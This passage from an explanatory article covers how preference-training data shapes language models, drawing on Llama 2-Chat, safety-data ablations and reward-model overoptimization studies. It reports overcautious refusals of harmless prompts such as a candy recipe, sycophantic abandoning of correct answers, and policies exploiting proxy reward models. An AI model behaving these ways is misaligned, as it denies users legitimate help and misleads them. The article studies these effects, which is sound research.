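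The share of comparisons that annotators marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" also rose sharply, while the share marked "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to improved policies, which made it harder to choose between two good responses. Harder prompts could also have contributed, since two responses may be equally poor.

Either way, the typical comparison became less informative about which response was better, and harder to predict. Meta's helpfulness reward model was about 55% accurate on near-ties and 81% accurate on the clearest comparisons, so moving 10% of a test set from the clearest category to the near-ties would lower the model's average accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Anyone comparing accuracy across batches would first need to separate the comparisons by strength of preference.

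### What changed from version to version

Through V4, Meta trained its policies with rejection sampling alone. The current policy generated several responses to each prompt, and Meta kept the one that the best available reward model scored highest. Meta then trained the next policy to imitate the selected responses. Anthropic's project instead used rejection sampling to pick responses to show to crowdworkers.

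After V4, Meta added proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and applied it to the policy that rejection sampling had produced. In rejection sampling, the policy generates all its responses before training begins, whereas in PPO it generates new ones after each update, so later responses reflect what it has already learned. Meta evaluated V5 both with and without PPO. Lambert described the benefit as a small nudge. The label "V5" therefore covers two policies that apparently used the same comparisons but differ in the amount and kind of training.

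Meta also changed its rejection sampling after V3. Until then, each version learned only from the responses of the version just before it. Although the models were improving overall, V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems, a problem Meta noticed by reading poems rather than through a formal test. Meta then began to include the best responses from all earlier versions. Touvron and colleagues report that this improved performance considerably, but they give no figures.

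The rhyming case shows that a skill can decline between versions even as the numbers of comparisons and rounds increase. A plausible explanation is that V2's selected responses contained too few good rhymes for V3 to learn from. If so, the loss came from the choice of training responses, and more comparisons might not have prevented it. Someone who looked only at the version numbers might conclude that preference training harms poetry up to V3 and then helps it.

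Another change after V3 had nothing to do with comparisons. The early versions tended to forget instructions such as "act as Napoleon" after a few turns. Meta's remedy, called Ghost Attention, involved these steps:

1. Take a set of conversations and add an instruction to every user message.
2. Have the latest policy write responses, which follow the instruction because it is always in view.
3. Remove the instruction from every user message except the first.
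4. Train the model on the result, leaving the earlier turns out of the loss.

The model thus learned to respond as if the instruction were still there. In Meta's human evaluation, a model without Ghost Attention always referred to the attribute it had been given, such as a hobby, at turn 2, but did so only 10% of the time at turn 4 and never at turn 6. With Ghost Attention, it succeeded every time up to turn 20. A graph of this ability by model version could therefore show a sudden jump caused by Ghost Attention rather than by preference data.

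Some other changes were less visible. Preference training altered the best temperature (the setting that controls how random the responses are) for rejection sampling, so Meta had to keep readjusting it. Meta also had more than 350 people try to provoke unsafe responses during the project and used data from these exercises in further training. Over several of these exercises, the average number of successful attacks per person per hour on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Touvron and colleagues offer little basis for judging how much each change contributed to such improvements, apart from an experiment that varied only the amount of safety data.

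Meta trained each new version from the base model, just as Anthropic had trained each weekly policy from the context-distilled model. V5 therefore did not continue V4's training, and earlier versions affected it only through the data, namely people's comparisons of those versions' responses and the responses that Meta selected for the next version to imitate.

### The same version at different sizes

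Llama 2-Chat came in four sizes (7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters), although Meta did not initially release the 34-billion model. Meta ran rejection sampling only with the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller ones on its responses. Comparing the same version across sizes therefore does not cleanly isolate how model size interacts with preference training.

This is a form of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. The 7-billion-parameter model learned from responses it might never have produced itself, whereas the 70-billion-parameter model learned from responses that it or an earlier version could already produce. The small models could have gained knowledge or style from these responses as well as a tendency toward what annotators preferred. Touvron and colleagues left the effect of this distillation for future work. Anthropic's small policies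 had a related problem because the comparisons came from much larger models, but they generated their own responses during reinforcement learning.

The PPO settings also differed. Meta set β, the strength of the KL penalty, to 0.01 for the two smaller sizes and 0.005 for the two larger ones. Each model trained for 200 to 400 steps of 512 responses, and Meta used results on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. One model could therefore have trained on about 102,000 responses and another on about 205,000, even though they had the same version number and their reward models were trained on the same comparisons.

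If V5 behaves differently at 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, the cause could be model size, the source of the responses it imitated, the strength of the penalty or the length of the PPO stage. Differences between versions at a single size are easier to interpret, especially at 70 billion, where no larger model supplied the responses. Even then, each version includes all the changes in data and method since the previous one.

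### Six rounds for Llama 3

Meta aligned its next generation of models in six rounds, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In each round, it collected new comparisons and trained the reward model on all those available so far. But it trained the policy with DPO mainly on the most recent batches, so that the comparisons would be closer to on-policy. The cumulative number of comparisons would therefore describe the reward model's training data much better than the data used in the last DPO stage. The paper breaks down the preference data only by percentage, such as 82% for general English, and gives no total, so the number of rounds is the more usable measure.

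However, a Llama 3 round is not equivalent to a Llama 2-Chat version. For Llama 3, Meta discarded pairs in which the chosen response was only slightly or marginally better, whereas it had kept pairs of every preference strength for Llama 2-Chat. Annotators could also edit the response they had chosen to improve it, so one judgment and one edit ranked three responses and yielded up to three comparisons. In each round, annotators compared responses from several models trained with different data and methods, and Meta again made the prompts harder as the models improved. It also averaged the parameters of models from different experiments at each stage of training, so the policy from a round could combine several training runs with different data or settings.

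## Raising only the amount of safety data in Llama 2-Chat

Touvron and colleagues at Meta tested the effect of safety data by training six variants of Llama 2-Chat. All six used the same helpfulness data, about 900,000 samples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety samples. They trained each variant from the pretrained Llama 2 model, with two passes over its data, but do not say which model size they used. This experiment is much cleaner than a comparison of versions V1 to V5, which differ in too many ways to show what more preference training did to the model's behavior.

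The samples were probably prompts with single responses rather than comparisons. Touvron and colleagues describe the safety data as part of the RLHF stage, but they trained the variants with Meta's recipe for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce one response to each prompt. Annotators had written only 27,540 such examples, so most of the million responses must have come from somewhere else, most likely Meta's rejection sampling. If so, the experiment shows the effect of giving a policy more safety training, which may differ from the effect of collecting more safety comparisons.

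### Safety scores and false refusals

Meta scored the variants' responses with its own safety and helpfulness reward models. As the safety data increased, the mean safety score rose substantially and responses with very low safety scores gradually disappeared. The mean helpfulness score stayed about the same, and Touvron and colleagues suggest this was because the training already included enough helpfulness data.

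They noticed, however, that the variants with more safety data answered some questions more cautiously, so they trained a classifier to detect false refusals. On the ordinary helpfulness prompts, the false refusal rate rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight among roughly 16,000. On 210 borderline prompts, which Meta had designed to sound dangerous but be harmless, it rose from 15% to 27%, or from about 32 refusals to about 57. One borderline prompt asks for a recipe for Christmas crack, a kind of candy.

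Even the lowest false-refusal rate on the borderline prompts is more than half the highest, so the added safety samples can't account for all the false refusals. Some of the helpfulness samples may have taught the model to refuse, or the classifier may have mislabeled other answers as refusals.

Touvron and colleagues also show how the variants responded to particular prompts. In one, a person taking part in a comedy roast asks for "hilariously spicy" jokes. In another, the model has to play a woman who loves Chicago pizza, thinks pineapple on pizza is an abomination, and is invited to go for a slice. In the last, the user asks what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like.

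| Safety data used | Roast jokes | Pizza invitation | "Sex in a pan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Jokes | Accepts in character | Describes a spicy Thai dish |
| 1% | Jokes with a short caution | Accepts in character | Describes an Asian stir-fry |
| 10% | Jokes with a short caution | Accepts in character | Describes a sexual activity |
| 25% | Refuses, then offers milder jokes | Accepts in character | Gives no clear answer and warns about consent |
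| 50% | Refuses | Accepts in character | Refuses and calls the question offensive |
| 100% | Refuses | Declines and objects to the word "abomination" | Warns about sexual safety |

These are single responses, so the exact percentages at which the behavior changes mean little, but they suggest that different prompts have different thresholds. Someone testing only the model trained with 50% of the safety data would have found nothing wrong with the pizza conversation.

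The examples also show a weakness in the safety score. On the dessert question, the safety reward model scored the response at 0.53 for the variant with no safety data and 0.92 for the variant with all of it, although the question was harmless and none of the variants recognized the dessert. Some of the rise in the mean safety score could therefore reflect overcaution. The helpfulness reward model did penalize the refusal in the pizza conversation, where its score fell from 0.81 with 50% of the safety data to 0.04 with all of it. Prompts like this are presumably too rare in the helpfulness test set to change the mean helpfulness score.

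### The total and the proportion

This experiment is better evidence about the effect of the amount of training than a comparison of successive versions, because the starting model, the helpfulness data and the recipe all stayed the same. New annotators, harder prompts or a change of algorithm therefore can't explain the differences between the variants. Chance differences between training runs could explain some of them, since Meta seems to have trained only one model at each level, but chance is unlikely to produce a steady trend across six models.

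Adding all the safety data raised both the total number of samples, from 900,000 to 1 million (11%), and the safety share, from 0% to 10%. Another variant that included safety data but kept the total at 900,000 would separate these changes. The table shows three of Meta's variants and two hypothetical ones.

| Variant | Helpfulness samples | Safety samples | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
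| Meta, no safety data | 900,000 | 0 | 900,000 | 0% |
| Meta, 10% of safety data | 900,000 | 10,000 | 910,000 | 1.1% |
| Meta, all safety data | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10% |
| Hypothetical, fixed total | 810,000 | 90,000 | 900,000 | 10% |
| Hypothetical, small | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10% |

Suppose the variant with no safety data falsely refuses 15% of borderline prompts and the variant with all the safety data refuses 27%. If the fixed-total variant refused 26%, then 11 of the 12 percentage points would come from the change in proportion and 1 from the larger total. If it refused 17%, only 2 points would come from the proportion and 10 from the total. The first result seems much more likely, because the total grows by only 11%.

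The fixed-total variant would still contain 90,000 safety samples, so it couldn't show whether their number or their share mattered. The small variant could help separate the two effects, because it has the same safety share as Meta's full mixture but a tenth of the safety samples, and the same number of safety samples as Meta's 10% variant but about nine times the share.

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) used a similar design in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. They trained four open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families with DPO on mixtures of safety and general comparisons, then tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. For a given number of safety comparisons, the models that also trained on general comparisons gave more unsafe answers, so a model's safety depends on the share of safety data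 as well as the amount. Llama 2-Chat's safety data might have worked differently if helpfulness data had made up less than 90% of the mixture.

The proportion also affects false refusals, though perhaps not simply. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) varied the share of general data in a supervised safety mixture for a small Brazilian-Portuguese model from 10% to 60%. The rate of false refusals did not rise or fall steadily, and the curve bent at a share of about 40% to 50%. They had turned to supervised training after three attempts at DPO failed to stop the model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the model learned to separate the chosen and rejected responses perfectly, but its output did not change at all.

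### Harmful compliance and the number of comparisons

Later experiments have varied the number of actual comparisons. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) used DPO to train a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on between 100 and 63,094 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. They also used a filtered subset in which every comparison has one safe and one unsafe response. They tested the model on harmful requests accompanied by instructions meant to suppress refusals. Before training, 34.9% of its responses gave usable help.

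| Comparisons | Harmful compliance, original data | Harmful compliance, filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (5,406 for filtered data) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 20,000 | 16.3% | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | – |

More comparisons made the model safer in both columns, which agrees with the Llama 2 experiment. But 5,406 filtered comparisons improved safety more than 63,094 unfiltered ones, so the number of comparisons is a useful measure only when the data is of the same kind.

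Guan and colleagues point out that larger datasets also meant more training steps. With two passes and batches of 256, the model would have updated its parameters about twice on 100 comparisons and about 490 times on the full dataset. The smallest datasets may have had no effect because the model barely trained. But the number of training steps can't explain why the filtered data did better, since its 5,406 comparisons allow only about 40 updates.

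The results for false refusals are much less consistent. After training on the same 5,406 filtered comparisons, the small Qwen model's rate of false refusals rose from 48% to 69%. The rate went from 3% to 5% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 11% to 9% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In experiments by Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, most of the safety gains came within the first 2,000 comparisons, except in the smaller Qwen model, which improved roughly in line with the amount of data. With close to 4,000 comparisons, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded toxic, while the other three models' refusal rates changed little.

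When the researchers used up to 100,000 comparisons, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's refusal rate stayed stable, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's rose as high as 35% with 50,000 comparisons, and 70% on the hardest prompts. The larger datasets drew on additional sources, so their content changed along with their size. The researchers also detected refusals by keywords such as "I apologize", which can count a polite, helpful answer as a refusal.

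False refusals may even fall again as the data grow. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), which trains models that read both images and text, reports an average safety score that rises from 87.9 with 1,000 examples to 95.9 with 20,000 and 96.9 with the full dataset. Its over-refusal score rises from 4.1 to 8.9 by 20,000 examples, then falls to 6.3. Someone who stopped at 20,000 would have concluded that more preference data always makes a model more overcautious. Meta's experiment could have missed a similar fall, because it ended when the safety data ran out.

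In all of these experiments, more safety data reduced harmful compliance, usually with diminishing returns. The results don't support a general rule about false refusals, so a researcher would have to measure those separately for each model and dataset.

### Sycophancy and the number of comparisons

More comparisons can also strengthen a behavior that nobody intended to teach. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied the open 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3. They asked it 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer with remarks such as "Are you sure?" Before DPO, the model switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time. They then trained copies of the model on random subsets of one DPO dataset.

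| Comparisons | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

A large Qwen model had written every chosen response and a much smaller one every rejected response, on the assumption that the larger model's would be better. No person had judged the comparisons. The larger model also gave in to challenges far more often than the smaller one. The dataset contained no obvious examples of giving in, and removing the 60,000 comparisons that seemed most responsible did not reduce the behavior. Blank and colleagues conclude that comparisons across the whole dataset each contribute slightly to the behavior, which would explain why 10,000 comparisons had little effect and 100,000 had a large one.

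With the chosen and rejected responses swapped, the model abandoned only 0.6% of its correct answers. The original and swapped datasets were the same size and contained the same text, but they moved this rate in opposite directions from its starting value. The number of comparisons may indicate how strongly a dataset changes a model's behavior, but not in which direction.

The result also depends on how researchers measure sycophancy. When the challenge named a particular wrong answer, the model gave in about 98% of the time both before DPO and after 100,000 comparisons, so this version of the test had no room to show an effect. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured three open models on three other sycophancy tests before and after preference training. Sycophancy rose in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Three of those four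 increases were in OLMo 3, in the same direction as the rise from 12.5% to 33.0% but far smaller. OLMo 3 already scored between 60% and 84% on these tests before preference training, so researchers who used only these tests could easily have concluded that the number of comparisons hardly matters.

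## How reward grows with the number of comparisons when the annotator is simulated

Researchers can count false refusals or abandoned answers with a fixed test, but overall improvement in a policy's responses is harder to measure because people have to judge new responses at every dataset size. A larger human dataset also usually takes longer to collect, and the annotators, prompts and policies change in the meantime, as they did at Anthropic and Meta. Some researchers avoid both problems by using a large reward model as the annotator.

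### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced this method at OpenAI. A large, fixed "gold" reward model defines how good each response is. The experiment then has four steps:

1. A policy writes pairs of responses to many prompts.
2. The gold model scores both responses in a pair, and the higher-scoring one counts as better.
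3. The researchers train a smaller reward model, known as the proxy, on some number of these comparisons.
4. They select or train for responses with high proxy scores, and use the gold model to check how good those responses really are.

The policy that writes the responses and the standard for judging them stay the same, so researchers can train one proxy on 5,000 comparisons and another on 50,000 from the same source. The gold model also gives every response a true score, which lets researchers measure overoptimization directly.

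The gold model in this first study was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Coste, Anwar and colleagues explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that the gold model is generally much larger than the proxies because real human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons and set aside 10% for testing. The response with the higher gold score always won, however small the gap, so the labels contained no noise. The researchers then shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

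### Overoptimization curves

They optimized against the proxy in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n responses, as Meta's rejection sampling did, but without training on the result. This still changes which responses are likely, and the KL divergence from the initial policy is approximately

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

That is 5.9 for the best of 1,000 responses and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. The other way was reinforcement learning with PPO. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores closely followed these formulas:

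best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. A larger α means a faster early gain, and a larger β means that overoptimization starts sooner. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is 1.25 standard deviations above the initial policy, at a KL divergence of 6.25. This corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses, and choosing from more would lower the gold score.

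The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, and the formula still predicted the gold scores well.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or overoptimization. So KL divergence is a reasonable measure of the amount of optimization within one method, but not between methods. DPO skips the reward model, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and related methods also get worse at high KL divergence.

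In the same study, a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started with better responses. But both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. With only two policy sizes tested, this is slight evidence that larger policies don't exploit a reward model's mistakes any faster.

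### Almost no learning below 2,000 comparisons

More comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing.

Reward models trained on 2,000 comparisons learned little, as measured by their pairwise loss. A model that gives every choice a probability of 50% has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. The average loss on held-out comparisons was 0.686 after one pass over the 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes. It was 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 comparisons. The three extra passes did not change the gold score, while four times as much data raised it substantially.

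Four passes over 2,000 comparisons take as many training steps as one pass over 8,000, so the small proxies lacked distinct comparisons rather than training steps. This supports counting distinct comparisons rather than passes over them, at least for reward models. It is also some evidence that more steps alone did not produce the trend that Guan and colleagues found with DPO.

The threshold of 2,000 comparisons probably doesn't apply everywhere. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies did not need much less data to cross it, which contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, and they thought their setup might be responsible. A narrow behavior may also need less data, since Guan's group made a model noticeably safer with 1,000 filtered comparisons.

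Above the threshold, the study found no simple law for dataset size. The constants α and β changed smoothly with the proxy's parameter count, roughly logarithmically, but varied less regularly with the number of comparisons.

Coste and colleagues found a similar trend with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 44 million parameters. They flipped 25% of the labels because human annotators often disagree about that much, and because overoptimization was hard to see in their best-of-n experiments without the noise. They also trained several proxies on identical data, changing only the random seed. In one set, the proxy with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. Using only one training run at each dataset size could therefore be misleading about how much the extra data helped.

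### The square-root-log law

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a law for dataset size. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, meaning the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows. The best achievable gain in true reward then grows roughly in proportion to

√(min{ln M, K}).

The smaller of K and ln M limits the gain. If K is smaller, extra comparisons don't help until the policy can move farther. If ln M is smaller, moving the policy farther doesn't help and risks overoptimization.

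The law comes from a simplified model of preference training. Imagine a large collection of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The dataset compares M pairs, chosen without any knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come. The starting policy also knows nothing about the rewards, so it earns μ on average. The gain is how far above μ a policy can get by using the comparisons, and the three researchers proved that

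gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof derives one limit from K and another from M.

The limit from K rests on a standard inequality from information theory. For any two probability distributions P and Q, and any quantity f,

average of f under P ≤ KL divergence of P from Q + ln(average of e^f under Q).

Let P describe what happens under the trained policy and Q what happens under the starting policy. Let f be t(R − μ), where R is the reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. The left side is then t times the gain, and the KL divergence is at most K. Under the starting policy, the choice of response has nothing to do with its reward, so R behaves like a random draw from the normal distribution, and the average of e^f is at most e^(t²σ²/2). Dividing everything by t gives

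gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This bound holds for every t and is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ. Each term then equals σ√(K/2), so the gain is at most σ√(2K). Intuitively, very good responses are rare under the starting policy, and making them common requires a large KL divergence. This bound agrees with the best-of-n formula from 2022, in which the gold score at first rises in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

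M limits the reward because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is still μ. A policy can therefore do no better than always choosing the best compared response that suits the prompt. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are suitable, so the limit depends on how good the best of them is likely to be.

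Let Z be the amount by which the best suitable response exceeds μ, or zero if none does. For any positive t, e^(tZ) is no larger than 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over all the suitable compared responses. Its average is therefore at most 1 + 2pM e^(t²σ²/2), which is no more than (1 + 2pM) e^(t²σ²/2). By Jensen's inequality, e raised to the average of tZ is no larger than the average of e^(tZ). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

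gain ≤ average of Z ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This has the same form as the bound from the KL budget, with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of t gives a limit of σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). The growth is slow because the best of many normal draws improves slowly as the number of draws increases. On average, the best of 100 draws is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9.

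Aouad and colleagues also described a dataset whose gain comes close to the limit, which shows that the limit isn't far too high. It uses all M comparisons on a group of about √(2M) responses, comparing every pair once, which reveals their complete ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, the group has 774 responses. The policy then picks the highest-ranked response from a random selection of the suitable ones, and the KL budget determines how large that selection can be. Since the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, the gain falls short of the limit by a factor of at most about √2 when M and K are large. If the labels are noisy, ranking responses by their share of wins gives the same rate of growth, although it may take more comparisons.

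### Testing the law with 300,000 comparisons

The experiment used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA, as the gold model, and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as the proxies. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the more than 40,000 human-annotated samples behind NVIDIA's reward models.

The prompts came from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and about a third concerned coding. For each of 1,000 prompts, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses, which the researchers divided into 300 pairs, for a total of 300,000 comparisons. They trained each proxy for one pass and examined it at ten dataset sizes between 600 and 300,000.

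They then tested the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they calculated the average gold score of the best-of-n answers for many values of n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average. They also tried exponential tilting, which makes each response more or less likely according to its proxy score. This approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but they did not train a policy for either method.

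The researchers fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to the ten results, with four choices of f. R² is the share of the variation in the results that the curve accounts for. The table shows four of the ten settings.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | R² for √ln M | R² for ln M | R² for √M | R² for M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
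| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The noisy labels came from the Bradley-Terry formula, so the response with the lower gold score was labeled as preferred in 33.6% of comparisons. Across all ten settings, R² for the proposed law was between 0.970 and 0.992 with exact labels and between 0.947 and 0.963 with noisy ones.

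The value of √ln M is 2.53 at 600 comparisons, 3.21 at 30,000 and 3.55 at 300,000. The first increase in dataset size is fiftyfold and adds 0.68, while the second is tenfold and adds 0.34. Under the law, the first 29,400 additional comparisons therefore produce two thirds of the improvement, and the next 270,000 produce the rest. If the law continued to hold, adding another 0.34 would require about 3.8 million comparisons in total.

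On a plot against the raw number of comparisons, this continuing growth would look like a plateau, so the logarithm is a better scale.

### How well the results support the law

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but is much less decisive about whether the gain follows √ln M or ln M. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, ln M fits slightly better with noisy labels and slightly worse with exact ones, and none of these differences is statistically significant. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, √ln M fits significantly better.

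The curves for √ln M and ln M are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape over this range. If they meet at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. Even a thousandfold increase to 300 million comparisons would not separate them much, adding 85% of the original rise if the gain follows √ln M and 111% if it follows ln M. For most practical purposes, the finding is that each doubling of the data adds about as much reward as the last, or slightly less. Anthropic had found much the same for reward-model accuracy with human comparisons.

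It is also unclear whether the comparisons themselves produced the gain, because the numbers of prompts and proxy updates grew in exact proportion to them. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Each update used 600 comparisons, so training consisted of one update at the smallest size and 500 at the largest. A curve based on the logarithm of M would fit equally well if M stood for prompts or updates, because multiplying M by a constant only shifts its logarithm.

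Adding prompts could easily matter more than adding comparisons per prompt, as the InstructGPT team's experience with ranked responses suggests. An experiment holding the number of prompts at 1,000 and varying the comparisons per prompt from 1 to 300 would show how much the extra comparisons add. OpenAI's four-pass experiment suggests that the number of updates is a less likely explanation, although it covered only datasets of 2,000 to 8,000 comparisons.

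The proof also relies on an assumption that doesn't hold in the experiment. In the simplified model, each response's reward is independent of the others, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. A policy can therefore gain only by choosing responses in the dataset. The test prompts and the responses to them were all new, so the model would predict no gain on this test. The proxies succeeded because good responses have features in common, which the model leaves out. The proof is a good reason to try √ln M, but it doesn't explain why the formula fits.

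The assumption that rewards are normally distributed is also only approximately true. Aouad and colleagues checked the gold scores for four test prompts and found that all four distributions had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. The law still fits well, which suggests that it does not depend closely on this assumption.

The experiment provides little evidence about how large the KL budget should be. Choosing the best of 8,192 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8. If p were 1, the law would imply that this divergence stops the gain from growing beyond about 3,000 comparisons, but the gain kept growing up to 300,000. That result would be consistent with the law if p were below about 0.01, but the researchers did not estimate p, and the fitted curves do not include it. They also used the gold scores to find the best n for each proxy. A developer using human annotators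 would need additional human judgments to find it.

### What a gold score leaves out

All these results depend on the assumption that a higher gold score means a better response. But the gold model is a reward model with its own mistakes, and Gao and colleagues list the gap between the labels and what people want as the main limitation of their work. Optimizing against a proxy may exploit mistakes that the gold model shares, and both scores would then rise, hiding the problem. This is especially likely if the two models come from the same family, as they did at OpenAI. The 2026 experiment has the advantage that its gold model and proxies came from different families.

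In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used as their gold model for creative writing a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. They trained policies with smaller Qwen3 models as judges. In one run, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated snapshot began with the same line. Human readers would presumably notice the repetition, but a model that compares only two stories at a time can't detect it. When the researchers compared two training methods with a different model as judge, the method with the higher gold scores won only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance.

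The same study gives another reason not to treat a reward model's accuracy as the final measure. The researchers saved one reward model at several points as it trained on a fixed set of comparisons. It agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of held-out comparisons after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained with the 250-step version reached higher gold scores.

### One fixed policy

In the experiment behind the square-root-log law, the same fixed policy generated every response used for training and testing. The law therefore describes how the gain grows within a single round, but not what happens when a developer trains a new policy and collects comparisons on its responses. The 2022 study did, however, derive a formula for repeated rounds from its reinforcement-learning curve.

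Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, show how much the choice of responses can matter. At Google DeepMind, they trained Gemma models with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 comparisons from a simulated annotator built from the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each comparison had its own prompt, whereas 200,000 comparisons in the MIT experiment would have covered only about 667 prompts. They measured how often the trained policy's responses beat those of the starting policy, and fitted the curve

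win rate = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in n divides the remaining loss rate by the same factor. This doesn't conflict with the square-root-log law, since a win rate can't exceed 100% and an average reward has no such ceiling.

When the starting policy wrote all the responses, the win rate improved slowly. The researchers also tried a method that updated the policy and the reward model after every 64 comparisons and requested comparisons for the pairs the reward model was most uncertain about. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched the result of 200,000 comparisons of the starting policy's responses. The number of comparisons is therefore a poor guide to the gain unless they are chosen the same way. But the faster method combined newer responses with more informative pairs and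 a modified training rule, so the tenfold reduction can't be attributed to newer responses alone.

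## What repeated rounds add when the annotator is simulated

Gao and colleagues trained each policy for a single round, but they used the resulting curve to predict what more rounds would add. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(α − β ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Suppose a developer moves the policy a total distance d in k equal legs, and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each leg. If the curve applies anew each time, one leg adds

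(d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)),

and all k legs together add

d(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k.

A single round would achieve d(α − β ln d) over the same distance, so using k rounds instead of one adds βd ln k. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, from two to three 0.41βd, from three to four 0.29βd, and from four to five 0.22βd.

With a single round, the gold score peaks at the distance d where ln d = α/β − 1, and the score there is βd. Compared with one round, two rounds over the same distance would gain 69% more, and four rounds would gain 139% more.

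Gao and colleagues link β mainly to the policy's drift away from the kind of responses in the reward model's training data. Fresh comparisons on the current policy can correct for that drift. The benefit of repeated rounds does not depend on α, which they link to random errors in the reward model's scores. Those errors remove a fixed share of the policy's apparent gain however often the developer retrains.

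Returns diminish in this formula only because the total distance d is fixed. The k rounds together gain k times what one round gains over a distance of d/k. If the developer continued every round until its gain peaked, k rounds would gain k times as much as one, at k times the distance and k² times the KL divergence. The formula therefore predicts that the total gain grows logarithmically with the number of rounds if the total distance is fixed, and linearly if every round reaches its peak.

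### What the formula assumes

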